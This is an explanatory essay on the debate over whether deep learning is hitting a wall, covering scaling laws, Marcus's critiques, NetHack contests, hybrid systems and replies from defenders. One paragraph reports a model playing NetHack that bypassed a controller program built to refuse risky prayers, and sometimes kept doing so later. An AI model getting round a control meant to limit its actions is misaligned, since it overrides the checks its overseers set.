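# The "hitting a wall" debate about deep learning and the part its lack of explanations plays in it

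## What counts as a wall, and three things called a lack of explanations

Deep learning trains a neural network with many layers on examples of a task, making small, repeated adjustments to the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. It became the best-known technique in artificial intelligence after 2012, when a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton achieved the best results on ImageNet, a challenge in recognizing objects in photographs. Warnings about the limits of neural networks go back at least to the 1980s and continued after this success. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* (2018) that the method "may well be approaching a wall", and he later published an essay in the magazine Nautilus titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Defenders point to what networks have achieved in computer vision and language.

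Both camps cite a lack of explanations, but they often mean different things by it. The meaning of "wall" also varies. Much of the disagreement depends on which meanings a speaker has in mind, so they need separating before the evidence can count for either side.

### How a network learns, and why new cases are the test

In a network that flags tumours in medical scans, the input units hold the brightness of each pixel. Every unit in the next layer multiplies those values by its own set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The following layer does the same with those outputs. At the end, a single output unit produces a number between 0 and 1, which a hospital could treat as the chance of a tumour. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training can change. Krizhevsky's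 network had 60 million parameters and trained on roughly a million pictures in about a thousand categories.

Training starts from random weights. The network scores a batch of scans for which doctors already know the diagnosis, and a formula called the loss condenses the gap between scores and diagnoses into one number. An algorithm called back-propagation then works out, for every weight, how much a small increase would raise or lower the loss. That list of slopes is the gradient, and each weight moves a little way against its slope:

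new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The cycle repeats many thousands of times, and nobody writes down a rule about what a tumour looks like. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what goes into the process: an architecture, a dataset, a task expressed as a loss, and an update rule like the one above. Researchers can inspect all of these and record every weight at every step.

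A network can have a low loss on its training scans and still be useless for the next patient, because with enough parameters it could in effect store each scan with its diagnosis. Developers therefore train it on only some of their scans and count its errors on the rest. Correct performance on those unseen scans is called generalization. Marcus points out that training data are always finite, so a system in use will always be given some pronunciation or image that differs from everything in its training set, and that networks perform best when new cases resemble the old ones.

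Even tests on held-out data can overstate how well a network works, because those data usually come from the same source as the training data. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites a well-known finding that image classifiers recognized cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. A test set full of cows in meadows would not have exposed this problem.

### Three claims under one word

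People who say deep learning is hitting a wall sometimes mean that measured progress is slowing. François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote the neural network library Keras, remarked in December 2017 that vision and speech had "entered diminishing returns territory", and Marcus quoted the remark at the start of his 2018 paper. This version of the claim is the easiest to check, by plotting a measure over time and looking for a plateau, a period in which scores stop rising or rise much more slowly. Plateaus can end, so finding one would not show that the method had reached its limit.

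A different claim is that some ability will remain unattainable however much data and computing power developers add. This is a wall in the strict sense, but progress everywhere else can still be rapid. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" since his Nautilus essay but maintained that his argument still held, because it concerned obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough. Looking back, he would only soften the title slightly, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all.

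The distinction is fair, but nobody can test a claim that an ability is unreachable unless the critic names the ability, and a way of measuring it, beforehand. "Genuine comprehension", which Marcus says the measures of scaling have failed to capture, has no agreed measure; Nguyen describes rival camps that judge understanding by behaviour, by internal organization or by contact with the physical world. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) makes a narrower and more testable claim. It reports that factual knowledge did not improve with model size in the way that procedural skills did, and suggests that some capabilities may never emerge in certain architectures "regardless of scale". A lack of improvement across the measured sizes is a reason to suspect a limit, but it proves nothing about sizes that nobody has trained.

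Another problem is unreliability. "Reliability is still a dream", Marcus wrote in *26 months of ridicule and failure*, despite daily claims of exponential progress. Suppose the tumour network gets 99 out of 100 scans right. That would look excellent on a chart of progress, but if nobody can tell which scan it got wrong, a radiologist still has to read all 100, and the hospital has saved very little.

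A person can hold any of these claims and reject the others. For example, rising scores refute the claim that progress is slowing, but they don't solve the hospital's trouble with the hundredth scan.

### What a scaling law predicts

Arguments about slowing tend to come back to scaling laws, which are fitted curves that predict how a network's error falls as its parameters, data or computing power grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. They measured the loss on text kept out of training. For each token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the figure they report is the average. Perfect prediction would give zero. When neither data nor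 training time held the model back, the results fitted

L(N) = (Nc/N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076 and Nc ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. Nc depends on how one cuts text into tokens and has no deeper meaning. The exponent is the interesting part. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of roughly 16%. For a model with 100 million parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.83, and for one with a billion, 2.38. In terms of probability, the typical chance that the model assigns to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from about 6% to about 9%. Halving the loss by size alone would take a model some 9,000 times larger.

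Either camp can cite this curve. It flattens almost at once on ordinary axes, which looks like a plateau, but it is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and Kaplan and colleagues found no bend in it over six orders of magnitude. They also described diminishing returns and said the trends must eventually level off, since no model can predict human text perfectly. They calculated that their equations would start to contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) recounts how Hoffmann and colleagues revised part of this picture in 2022 by finding a better way to divide computing power between model size and data.

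All of this concerns loss, and a loss 16% lower does not mean 16% more questions answered correctly. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that smooth improvement in loss may hide qualitative changes in what a model can do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models' loss with their performance on each of 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training sets looked better. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and say better techniques may handle the irregularities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries one such technique but still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge.

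*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, reports that models with equal loss have similar abilities, even when their sizes or architectures differ, as long as the mix of training text stays fixed. This finding is compatible with the irregular tasks. Loss can be a good guide to how capable a model is once developers have trained it and tested others like it, without reliably predicting which tasks a much larger model will manage. So a smooth scaling curve is evidence against the claim that loss has stopped falling, but it leaves open whether a particular ability lies behind a wall.

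### Three missing explanations

"Explanation" needs the same treatment. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), the neuroscientist Jessica Thompson observes that an explanation answers a why-question about a particular phenomenon, and that people explain phenomena, not objects as such. Whether a network is a black box therefore depends on the question. A network is completely transparent in the sense that all its parameters and activities are accessible, so if something still seems unexplained, we have to say what it is. For the tumour network, it could be at least three things.

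Nobody has a complete theory of deep learning that explains why training produces a network that works on new patients. The complaint that deep learning is "alchemy" is about this gap. Nobody can derive from the architecture, the training scans and the update rule how often the network will be wrong at another hospital. Classical statistics suggests that very large models should generalize worse than simpler ones, yet larger networks tend to generalize better, as Nguyen notes, and existing theory often fails to specify in advance when a network will stay reliable. Simon and colleagues argue that parts of a theory are now emerging, but concede that no unified framework explains why or how networks do what they do. The scaling law has no accepted derivation either. Kaplan and colleagues admitted in 2020 that they had no solid theoretical understanding of it, and six years later Simon and colleagues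 still write that the source of the exponent is unknown.

An output explanation is an account of why a network produced a particular result, such as flagging a scan. An engineer could print every multiplication that led from the scan's pixels to a score of 0.93, but the printout would run to millions of lines and contain nothing that a radiologist could agree or disagree with, such as a remark that the growth has an irregular edge. Opacity is the condition in which people can read a network's calculations in full and still not understand them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reduce it by finding the internal parts of a network that produce a given behaviour. Simon and colleagues liken that work to biology, and the theory of training to physics.

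The remaining thing the network may lack is an explanatory model, meaning its own representation of what causes what. Training pushed its weights only towards matching scans with diagnoses, so it may contain only correlations between pixel patterns and a label. A radiologist knows that scar tissue can resemble a tumour, and can describe what the next scan should look like if the treatment works. An explanatory model would support answers of that sort. According to Nguyen, researchers still dispute whether networks form even partial models of the world, especially networks that play board games or generate video.

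Any one of these can be missing while the other two are present. For example, a formula might score a growth on five measurements, including its diameter and the roughness of its edge. Ordinary statistics explains why such a formula works on new patients from the same population, and anyone can see when the diameter raised a patient's score. But the formula contains no causes, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if a drug shrank the growth.

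Now suppose that a theory of training exists and that the network does contain a model of the disease, spread over 60 million parameters. The doctor with the flagged scan may be no better off, because theories of large systems usually deal in averages. Kaplan and colleagues compare their own equations to the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas and leaves out the path of any molecule. Simplified networks already show how far an average can go without a reason for the single case. Theorists replace a network f by its straight-line approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

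f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where x is the scan and ∇f holds the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. With squared error as the loss and small steps, training then reduces to a problem that statisticians know how to solve, and Simon and colleagues describe accurate predictions of the average error on new data. The predictions contain no reason, in terms a doctor could check, for the score of one scan. They also come at a price, since networks in this simplified form do not develop new internal features during training as real ones do, and the theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs.

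The theory could also be the only thing missing. Interpretability researchers might trace the flag on this scan to a part of the network that responds to irregular edges, and find another part that tracks how tumours grow and yields correct answers to "what if" questions. The first finding would give them an output explanation, and the second would show that the network has an explanatory model. They still wouldn't know why small steps from random weights led to such a network, or whether they would do so again with different scans.

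### When a missing explanation is to blame

A field can lack an explanation and also face a limit without the first causing the second. Nguyen observes that medicine achieves reliable outcomes with only a partial understanding of the mechanisms. A lack of explanation accounts for a limit only if it causes the limit and supplying the explanation would remove the limit.

Suppose the tumour network fails at a second hospital because it learned to rely on a small mark that the first hospital's scanner for suspected cancers printed in the corner of each image. An output explanation would reveal this immediately, but it would not change the weights, and the network would keep failing until somebody covered the marks and retrained it. The failure came from a coincidence in the data, which went unnoticed because there was no output explanation. A theory of training might have told the developers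 beforehand how many hospitals to collect scans from. The lack of an explanatory model may have contributed more directly, because a network that represented the disease separately from the mark might have kept working where there was no mark. Confirming this would require building such a network and counting its errors at the second hospital.

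## The critics' case that deep learning is reaching a plateau

Critics of deep learning worry mostly about inputs unlike the ones a network trained on, as when the tumour network moves to a second hospital. Marcus's 2018 paper lists ten limits on what deep learning can do, or do dependably, and nine of the ten headings include the words "thus far". He gives no measurements of how quickly results were improving. He cites Chollet's remark about diminishing returns, which is the closest he comes to evidence of a slowdown, but it covered only problems where deep learning had already brought large gains.

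### Ten limits and a shared cause

Four of the limits describe networks that work well only near their training data. Networks need thousands or millions of examples, whereas a person told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 can use the word at once. They are also bad at applying what they learn to new situations. A network that had learned the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle. Networks also depend on a stable world, and they are easy to fool. Image classifiers have mistaken lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs and 3D-printed turtles for rifles.

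The best-measured example is a reading test called SQuAD, in which a system receives a passage and a question and marks the words that answer it. One network correctly picked out John Elway as the winning quarterback in a Super Bowl. Robin Jia and Percy Liang then inserted distractor sentences into the passages, such as one about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl". Marcus reports that mean accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. The drop suggests that the models had often matched surface features of the question to the passage, but results from sixteen models from 2017 don't rule out that another network would do better.

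Four more limits concern structure that networks do not represent. The language networks of the time treated a sentence as a row of words, with no division into main and embedded clauses. "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" contain the same words, and a system that misses the difference in structure can't infer who is leaving whom. That makes open-ended inference, which means drawing conclusions the text never states, even harder. Developers also had no straightforward way to give a network knowledge that people already have, so a network learning how towers of blocks fall had to approximate Newton's laws from pixels. Finally, networks learn correlations without any built-in representation of causes. Height and vocabulary rise together in children because both come with growing up, but the correlation alone doesn't rule out that getting taller teaches a child words.

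The remaining items on the list are opacity and the difficulty of engineering with networks. On the engineering difficulty, Marcus cites the machine learning researcher Léon Bottou's comparison with aircraft design. Aircraft designers build complex systems out of simpler ones whose performance they can guarantee, but machine learning offers no comparable guarantees.

Marcus believes that many of these problems are extensions of a single problem, which he illustrates with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, with each number written in binary and one input unit and one output unit for each digit. All the training examples were even numbers. The networks correctly copied some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number, answering 14 when given 15, for instance.

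The update rule explains why. For a single weight it comes to

change in weight = −η × (error signal at the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit)

An even number ends in 0 in binary, so the input unit for the last digit was off in every training example, and the weights leading out of it never changed from their random starting values. The output unit for the last digit had a target of 0 every time and learned to stay off. So 15, which is 1111 in binary, came out as 1110, or 14. Adding hidden units or layers did not help.

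Marcus calls the region around the training examples the training space. He argues that networks can interpolate inside it but can't extrapolate beyond it, and he gives this as his main reason for seeking other methods for general intelligence. He allows one exception, convolution, which applies the same weights all over an image so a network can recognize an object wherever it appears.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Marcus draws. "Copy every digit except the last, which is always 0" fits all the even numbers just as well as "copy every digit", so the data did not determine the answer. People prefer to copy every digit because of assumptions they already hold. Networks that train on much more varied data will also have fewer inputs that never change. The dispute is therefore about how much of the world remains outside the training space, and whether developers can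 afford to extend the training data to cover it.

Marcus named some tests in advance, which makes his claim easier to check than most. They include answering open-ended questions about any video, learning one computer game in a way that improves play at a very different one, and getting a robot to assemble tents and IKEA shelves from instructions.

### Too many images, too much computing

In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) estimate how small a share of possible images a dataset can contain. Both are computer vision researchers who say they spend half their time criticizing networks and the other half defending them. They imagine a graphics program that draws a single object according to 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and texture. If each setting can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 1,000¹³, or 10³⁹, different images. A dataset of a billion images would contain one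 in every 10³⁰ of them. Adding a second object or hiding part of the first would make the number of possible images larger still.

Small versions of the problem had already appeared. One widely used detector's average precision on the same computer-generated sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, depending on the viewpoint. When researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle, a network labelled the monkey a human and the guitar a bird. Yuille and Liu add that datasets for self-driving cars almost never contain babies sitting in the road.

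The number of possible images doesn't determine how many examples a learner needs, however. Yuille and Liu themselves estimate that a person sees about a billion images a year, and people still recognize sofas from new angles. The number of possible images is an obstacle only for a learner that needs an example close to every new case. Yuille and Liu describe networks as learners of this kind, roughly dictionaries of templates that can interpolate between stored patterns but not go much beyond them. They base this description on studies that they call impressionistic. If the description is right, networks "in their current forms" face a wall wherever scenes vary freely. Medical imaging might be an exception because anatomy varies less, with the pancreas always close to the duodenum.

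The cost of going on regardless is the subject of Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. Suppose that developers want to halve a network's error. Statistical theory says that error can generally fall no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so they need at least four times as many. If the network is to keep more parameters than examples, it needs four times as many parameters too. Training cost grows with the product of the two, so the bill rises at least 16-fold. In general,

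computing ∝ (1/error)⁴ at best

The growth in computing was much worse in practice. Thompson and colleagues examined 1,058 papers and found that on ImageNet, the computing needed for one pass through a network grew with about the ninth power of performance (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9). A cruder measure, which multiplies the number of processors by their speed and the training time, gave a power of about 14. They then extended the trends to lower error rates, and the table gives the more optimistic of their two projections.

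| Benchmark | Best error in 2020 | Target | Extra computing | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (naming objects) | 11.5% | 5% | 10⁵ times | $10¹¹ |
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 1% | 10¹⁴ times | $10²⁰ |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 4.6% | 2% | 10² times | $10⁷ |
| MS COCO (locating objects) | 46.7% | 30% | 10⁹ times | $10¹⁵ |
| WMT 2014 (English to French) | 54.4% | 30% | 10¹¹ times | $10¹⁵ |

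Under the less optimistic projection, which uses an exponential curve that fits past results about equally well, reaching 5% error on ImageNet would take 10¹³ times as much computing.

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anybody to pay these sums. They concluded that performance would stagnate unless developers found much more efficient methods, which leaves 5% error attainable. Their projection is also very sensitive to the exponent. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% takes about 115,000 times as much computing if the exponent is 14, 1,800 times as much if it is 9 and only 28 times as much if it is 4, the theoretical value. They estimated that three years of better algorithms had been worth a tenfold increase in computing, but were unsure whether this held for the best systems. At that pace, better algorithms alone would take 15 years to provide a factor of 10⁵. A network that reached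 5% error would refute the projection only if it had needed neither the projected computing nor the efficiency gains they called for.

### The argument of the 2022 essay

Marcus's Nautilus essay opens with Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that networks would soon outdo radiologists, then turns to errors on unusual cases. A Tesla in "Full Self Driving" mode failed to recognize a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, and the driver had to take over. Another system mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplow. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a story in which somebody with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. Marcus doesn't mind such mistakes when a phone is sorting photographs of rabbits, but he objects to unreliability in work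 where one error can kill someone.

The usual remedy was to train larger networks on more data. Marcus objects that scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever", and compares them to Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips that arguably began to slow in the 2010s. Scaling laws have no accepted derivation, so nobody can say how far they will hold, but this isn't evidence that they are about to fail.

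In the Nautilus essay, Marcus also claims that a slowdown had already begun. He writes that research at DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3 showed scaling starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and that a Google paper found larger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. Because these examples are dated and name specific qualities, they can be tested against later models.

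He then proposes bringing back symbol manipulation, which means representing things by symbols and applying exact rules to them, as in algebra and ordinary software. The rule x = y + 2 gives the right answer for any y, including values nobody has tried. The 1997 networks had no such rules, whereas a program with the single instruction "return the input" would have handled 15 as easily as 14.

### What happened at NetHack

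Marcus's main evidence for symbols is a contest over NetHack, a text-based computer game from 1987. To win, a player must descend through about 50 levels of a dungeon, retrieve an amulet and climb back out. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and a player whose character dies must start again from nothing. In 2021, researchers from Facebook and several universities ran the contest at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and opened it to any kind of program. They ranked the entries by number of wins and then by median score. Marcus writes in the Nautilus essay that a purely symbolic system beat the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1 that December.

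*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) confirms most of this. Symbolic programs took the top three places, and the best had a median score nearly three times that of the best neural entry. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) puts the ratio at over four. The winner, AutoAscend, was a collection of hand-written strategies that could interrupt one another. It stopped exploring to fight when a monster appeared, and stopped fighting when it needed emergency healing. In a fight, it scored 34 possible actions by a formula and took the highest. It also had a rule to pray when the character was fainting from hunger, unless it had prayed within the last 500 turns.

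The neural entry in that comparison, from a team called RAPH, was itself a hybrid. It used a neural network for fighting and hand-written rules for eating, exploring, managing the inventory and choosing when to apply each skill. The 3 to 1 ratio is therefore between a symbolic program and a hybrid, which makes it odd support for an essay that recommends hybrids, although the hybrid did beat the other neural entries.

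Symbolic programs did not come close to mastering NetHack either. The winning entry's median score was 5,300 points, which Hambro and colleagues describe as only just above a beginner's score. A player needs at least 12,200 points to win, and human winners average 6.98 million. No program won any of the more than half a million evaluation games, according to the organizers' NetHack Challenge report.

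Marcus suspects that the neural entries lost because every dungeon is new, so a network can't memorize or approximate the board. But the neural entries trained on freshly generated dungeons, so new layouts were not outside their experience the way odd numbers were for the 1997 networks. The organizers instead stress that programmers could write down what they knew about the game and that their programs could keep its full state in memory. The networks had to discover strategies from rare rewards and work out which earlier moves had earned them.

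The NetHack Challenge report may contain the strongest evidence for Marcus. Both winning symbolic teams had intended to enter the neural track but switched because their symbolic methods scaled much better. Still, the best neural entry had a median score nearly five times that of the organizers' 2020 baseline, so neural methods were behind in 2021 but had not reached a plateau.

### The case for hybrid systems

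In Nautilus, Marcus gave four reasons for combining neural networks with symbols. First, much of the world's knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and he thinks it foolish to make a system relearn all of it. Second, deep learning on its own struggles even with arithmetic. Third, symbols are better suited to many other tasks, including reasoning through complex scenarios, querying databases and formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. Fourth, networks are black boxes. Marcus doesn't want to abandon them, because purely symbolic systems have done poorly at recognizing images and speech. In 2018 he had compared deep learning to a power screwdriver and argued that other tools, such as hammers, are also needed.

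Marcus's examples of existing hybrids include AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combined neural networks with a tree search through possible moves and replies. These examples show that hybrids can succeed, but they also make the two sides of the dispute harder to distinguish. If AlphaGo counts as a hybrid, so might any network with access to a calculator or a programming language. Rapid progress by such systems would then fit both Marcus's recommendation and the optimism of the people he criticizes.

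*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) tests the benefit of code in NetHack more directly than the contest did, because it compares the same network with and without skills written as code. The network, OpenAI's GPT-5, had no prior training on the task. It reached 4.64% on a measure of progress through the game when it used the skills, and 1.78% when it chose basic actions one by one. With the skills, its mean score was 1,279 rather than 233, and it processed about a seventh as much text per game. Each figure comes from 32 games.

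The benefit also depends on whether the network uses the rules. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 playing NetHack with a controller program that refuses risky prayers. In one game, the model bypassed the controller, prayed and died with 576 points. In another, later in its learning, it waited for the controller's approval and scored 25,822. It still sometimes bypassed the controller in later runs. These two games are illustrative, and their scores can't be compared with the contest's medians.

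Systems built on hand-written knowledge can plateau too. Thompson and colleagues simulated a prediction problem with 1,000 possible factors, only ten of which mattered. A model given exactly those ten needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. A flexible model using all 1,000 factors needed 1,500 observations to match it, or 175 with a penalty on unnecessary factors. But a model given nine of the right factors and one wrong one learned quickly and then stopped improving, and with enough data the flexible model overtook it. Hybrids are meant to avoid this trade-off, but whether one does depends on how good its rules are and whether learning can correct them.

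### Where explanation enters

Opacity is the fifth of the ten limits in Marcus's 2018 paper. He writes that how much it matters in the long run "remains unclear". Opacity might not matter if a system is robust and self-contained enough, but being able to find and fix faults could be crucial if the system has to work inside a larger one. People who use networks for medical diagnosis or financial trades might also want reasons for a decision. In the Nautilus essay, opacity is the last of the four reasons for hybrids, and it plays no part in the argument that scaling may fail.

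Marcus therefore does not treat opacity as the reason deep learning is hitting a wall. His 1997 networks show that a network can be limited even when we understand its errors. We can explain exactly why they turned 15 into 14, but they still can't copy odd numbers. He does hint at a connection in the Nautilus essay when he says that developers often don't know how to respond to a wrong answer except by gathering more data. Opacity would then make improvement slow and expensive, but he doesn't develop the point.

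The lack of an explanatory model is much closer to Marcus's central complaint. Causation is seventh on his 2018 list, and he recalls objecting in 2012 that deep learning had no way to represent causal relationships, such as those between diseases and their symptoms. Yuille and Liu go further and say that overcoming the combinatorial explosion requires learning causal models of the three-dimensional world and how it produces images. They also suspect that progress in AI will need interpretable models, for debugging and for guarantees of performance and safety, but concede that reasonable people can disagree.

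*Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (Tsimenidis, 2020), a commentary on Marcus's 2018 paper, claimed that progress had begun to plateau. Tsimenidis argued that a network registers only statistical regularities among numbers, without causes or hierarchy, and therefore can't explain its decisions in terms that mean anything to people. But the absence of causes doesn't by itself make a model opaque, since the formula for scoring a growth contains no causes and is still transparent.

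## The defenders' case from successes in vision and language

Defenders of deep learning mostly answer its critics by pointing to the obstacles it has already overcome. In 2022 the magazine Noema published a reply to Marcus by Jacob Browning, who works on the philosophy of AI at New York University, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. They argued that critics had been declaring obstacles insurmountable since the 1960s, and that each had turned out to be temporary. The record is impressive, especially in vision and language. How strongly it suggests that networks will overcome the next obstacle depends on how they overcame the earlier ones.

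### From labelled photographs to plain text

In the ImageNet challenge, a program could suggest five labels for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The 2012 entry by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had a top-5 error of 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%. By 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft had reached 3.57% with ResNet, a much deeper kind of network. (The 11.5% that Thompson and colleagues gave as the best ImageNet error in 2020 comes from a stricter measure, which allows only one guess.)

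Older vision programs used features that people had designed, such as SIFT, which describes the patch of an image around a distinctive point. Krizhevsky's network learned its own features from labelled pictures. Its victory showed that hand-designed features were not indispensable. It also showed that there was now enough data and computing power to make large networks useful, which had been a practical worry in the 1990s.

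The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2018), in *Deep Learning: Philosophical Issues*, explains how these networks differ from those of the 1980s. A convolutional unit responds to one small pattern, such as a vertical line, anywhere in the image. A pooling unit then passes on only the strongest response from several neighbouring units, so the network can detect a line whatever its position or orientation. The next layer can combine lines into angles, and later layers can combine angles into objects. Networks of the 1980s usually had no more than three or four layers, whereas the newer ones have from five to 250 or more. Each layer can reuse what the previous one computed, which on some problems makes a deep network exponentially more efficient than a shallow one with the same number of units.

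Engineers got deep learning to work well in vision and language before they had an agreed explanation of why it does. Buckner describes three popular explanations, which may or may not compete with one another, and reports significant uncertainty among specialists.

AI had struggled with translation for much longer. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt predicted that his learning machines would eventually translate languages, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later listed translation among the fields where AI was stagnating. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) recounts both episodes. In 2016 Google began replacing a system that assembled translations from stored phrase pairs with a neural network that read the whole sentence and wrote the translation piece by piece. Google's researchers reported that the network cut translation errors by an average of 60% in side-by-side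 comparisons by human raters, though the test used isolated, simple sentences. The result showed that a network could translate usefully without hand-written grammatical rules. However, the system it replaced was also statistical, so the comparison did not test a network against a rule-based system.

ImageNet and translation required people to supply answers, as labels or translated sentences, and critics objected that most problems don't come with millions of such answers. Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero had avoided labels by learning from rewards, but Buckner points out that such methods had worked only where something like a game score was available. Language models avoid labels because the text they learn to predict contains the answers. Browning and LeCun say that this approach, called self-supervised learning, made the objection about labels moot, citing GPT-3 as an example.

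The successes in vision and language still required a great deal of data. A person can learn a made-up word such as "schmister" from one sentence, while a language model is trained on far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime. None of these successes required a model to handle inputs very different from its training data, which was the critics' main concern. ImageNet's test photographs, for example, came from the same source as its training photographs.

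### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that methods that can use more and more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem, and by a large margin.

He begins with chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to others who used statistical models that did much more computation. Deep learning later replaced those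 models, using still more computation and less human knowledge.

Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if their computing power were fixed. Mikel Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) quotes a 1987 estimate that computing had become about ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, costs fall only fourfold during a three-year project, and clever use of human knowledge could easily bring a larger gain. Over the 20 years between the victories in chess and Go, costs would fall 10,000-fold. In Sutton's account, hand-built systems are therefore the ones that plateau.

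Sutton's cases are real, but they support search and learning in general rather than neural networks in particular. The 1997 chess program hardly learned at all. Statistical speech models beat earlier methods and later lost to newer ones, so a method that has benefited from computing power for decades can still be replaced. Deep learning could be replaced too, without contradicting anything Sutton wrote.

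It is also hard to say what counts as building in knowledge. Marcus lists AlphaGo as a hybrid, whereas Sutton treats search in Go as a victory over methods built on human knowledge. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, which are assumptions about the world chosen by people. As Buckner puts it, convolution assumes that a feature can occur anywhere in an image, and pooling assumes that its exact position doesn't matter. Networks find solutions much faster when these assumptions hold, but nobody knows how far they hold for more abstract kinds of thinking. The lesson may be that a few broad assumptions stay useful longer than many specific ones.

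Sutton considers the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. He thinks developers should build in only methods for discovering such things. If he is right, we should expect people to be unable to summarize what a good network has learned. But his cases compare only how well systems performed, not whether anyone could understand them.

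### Can a network learn to use symbols?

Browning and LeCun's history of obstacles looks like this:

| When | Supposed wall | What got networks past it |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Networks could not solve non-linear problems | Back-propagation, in the 1980s |
| 1980s | Networks were difficult to train | Simpler programs and standard architectures, in the 1990s |
| 1990s | Too little data and computing power | ImageNet and graphics cards, by 2012 |
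| After 2012 | Too much need for hand-labelled data | Self-supervised learning, as in GPT-3 |
| 2022 | Symbolic reasoning | Still in dispute |

Both sides agree that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. Marcus wants developers to build in that ability as a module with exact rules, while Browning and LeCun think a network can learn it from examples. Browning and LeCun also object to the module on technical grounds. Training works by following slopes, so a slight change to a weight has to produce a slight change in the output. An exact rule's output usually stays the same when its input changes slightly, but jumps at certain points. Its slope is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and back-propagation can't determine which way to adjust the weights that feed into it.

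Browning and LeCun admit that networks did not yet use symbols reliably. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E could produce a Roman sculpture of a bearded philosopher in glasses and a tropical shirt, but when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. It could handle prompts in which all the properties belonged to one object, but had trouble dividing them between two.

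Browning and LeCun think people disagree about such failures because they disagree about whether reasoning comes in degrees. If it does, DALL-E reasons a little, and a better network will reason more. They attribute to Marcus the view that symbolic reasoning is all or nothing. On that view, DALL-E has no rule for attaching a property to an object, so its correct pictures only imitate reasoning.

Behaviour alone may not quickly settle whether a network reasons. Suppose a network gets each step of a calculation right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will finish a 100-step calculation without a mistake only about 37% of the time, which makes it look as though it never grasped the rule. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, it will finish about 90% of the time. This gradual improvement would look as though the network had suddenly learned to reason, yet it would still almost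 always fail on calculations of 10,000 steps, which a program with the exact rule would complete. Engineers can usefully measure how the error rate changes as problems get longer without deciding whether the network "really" reasons.

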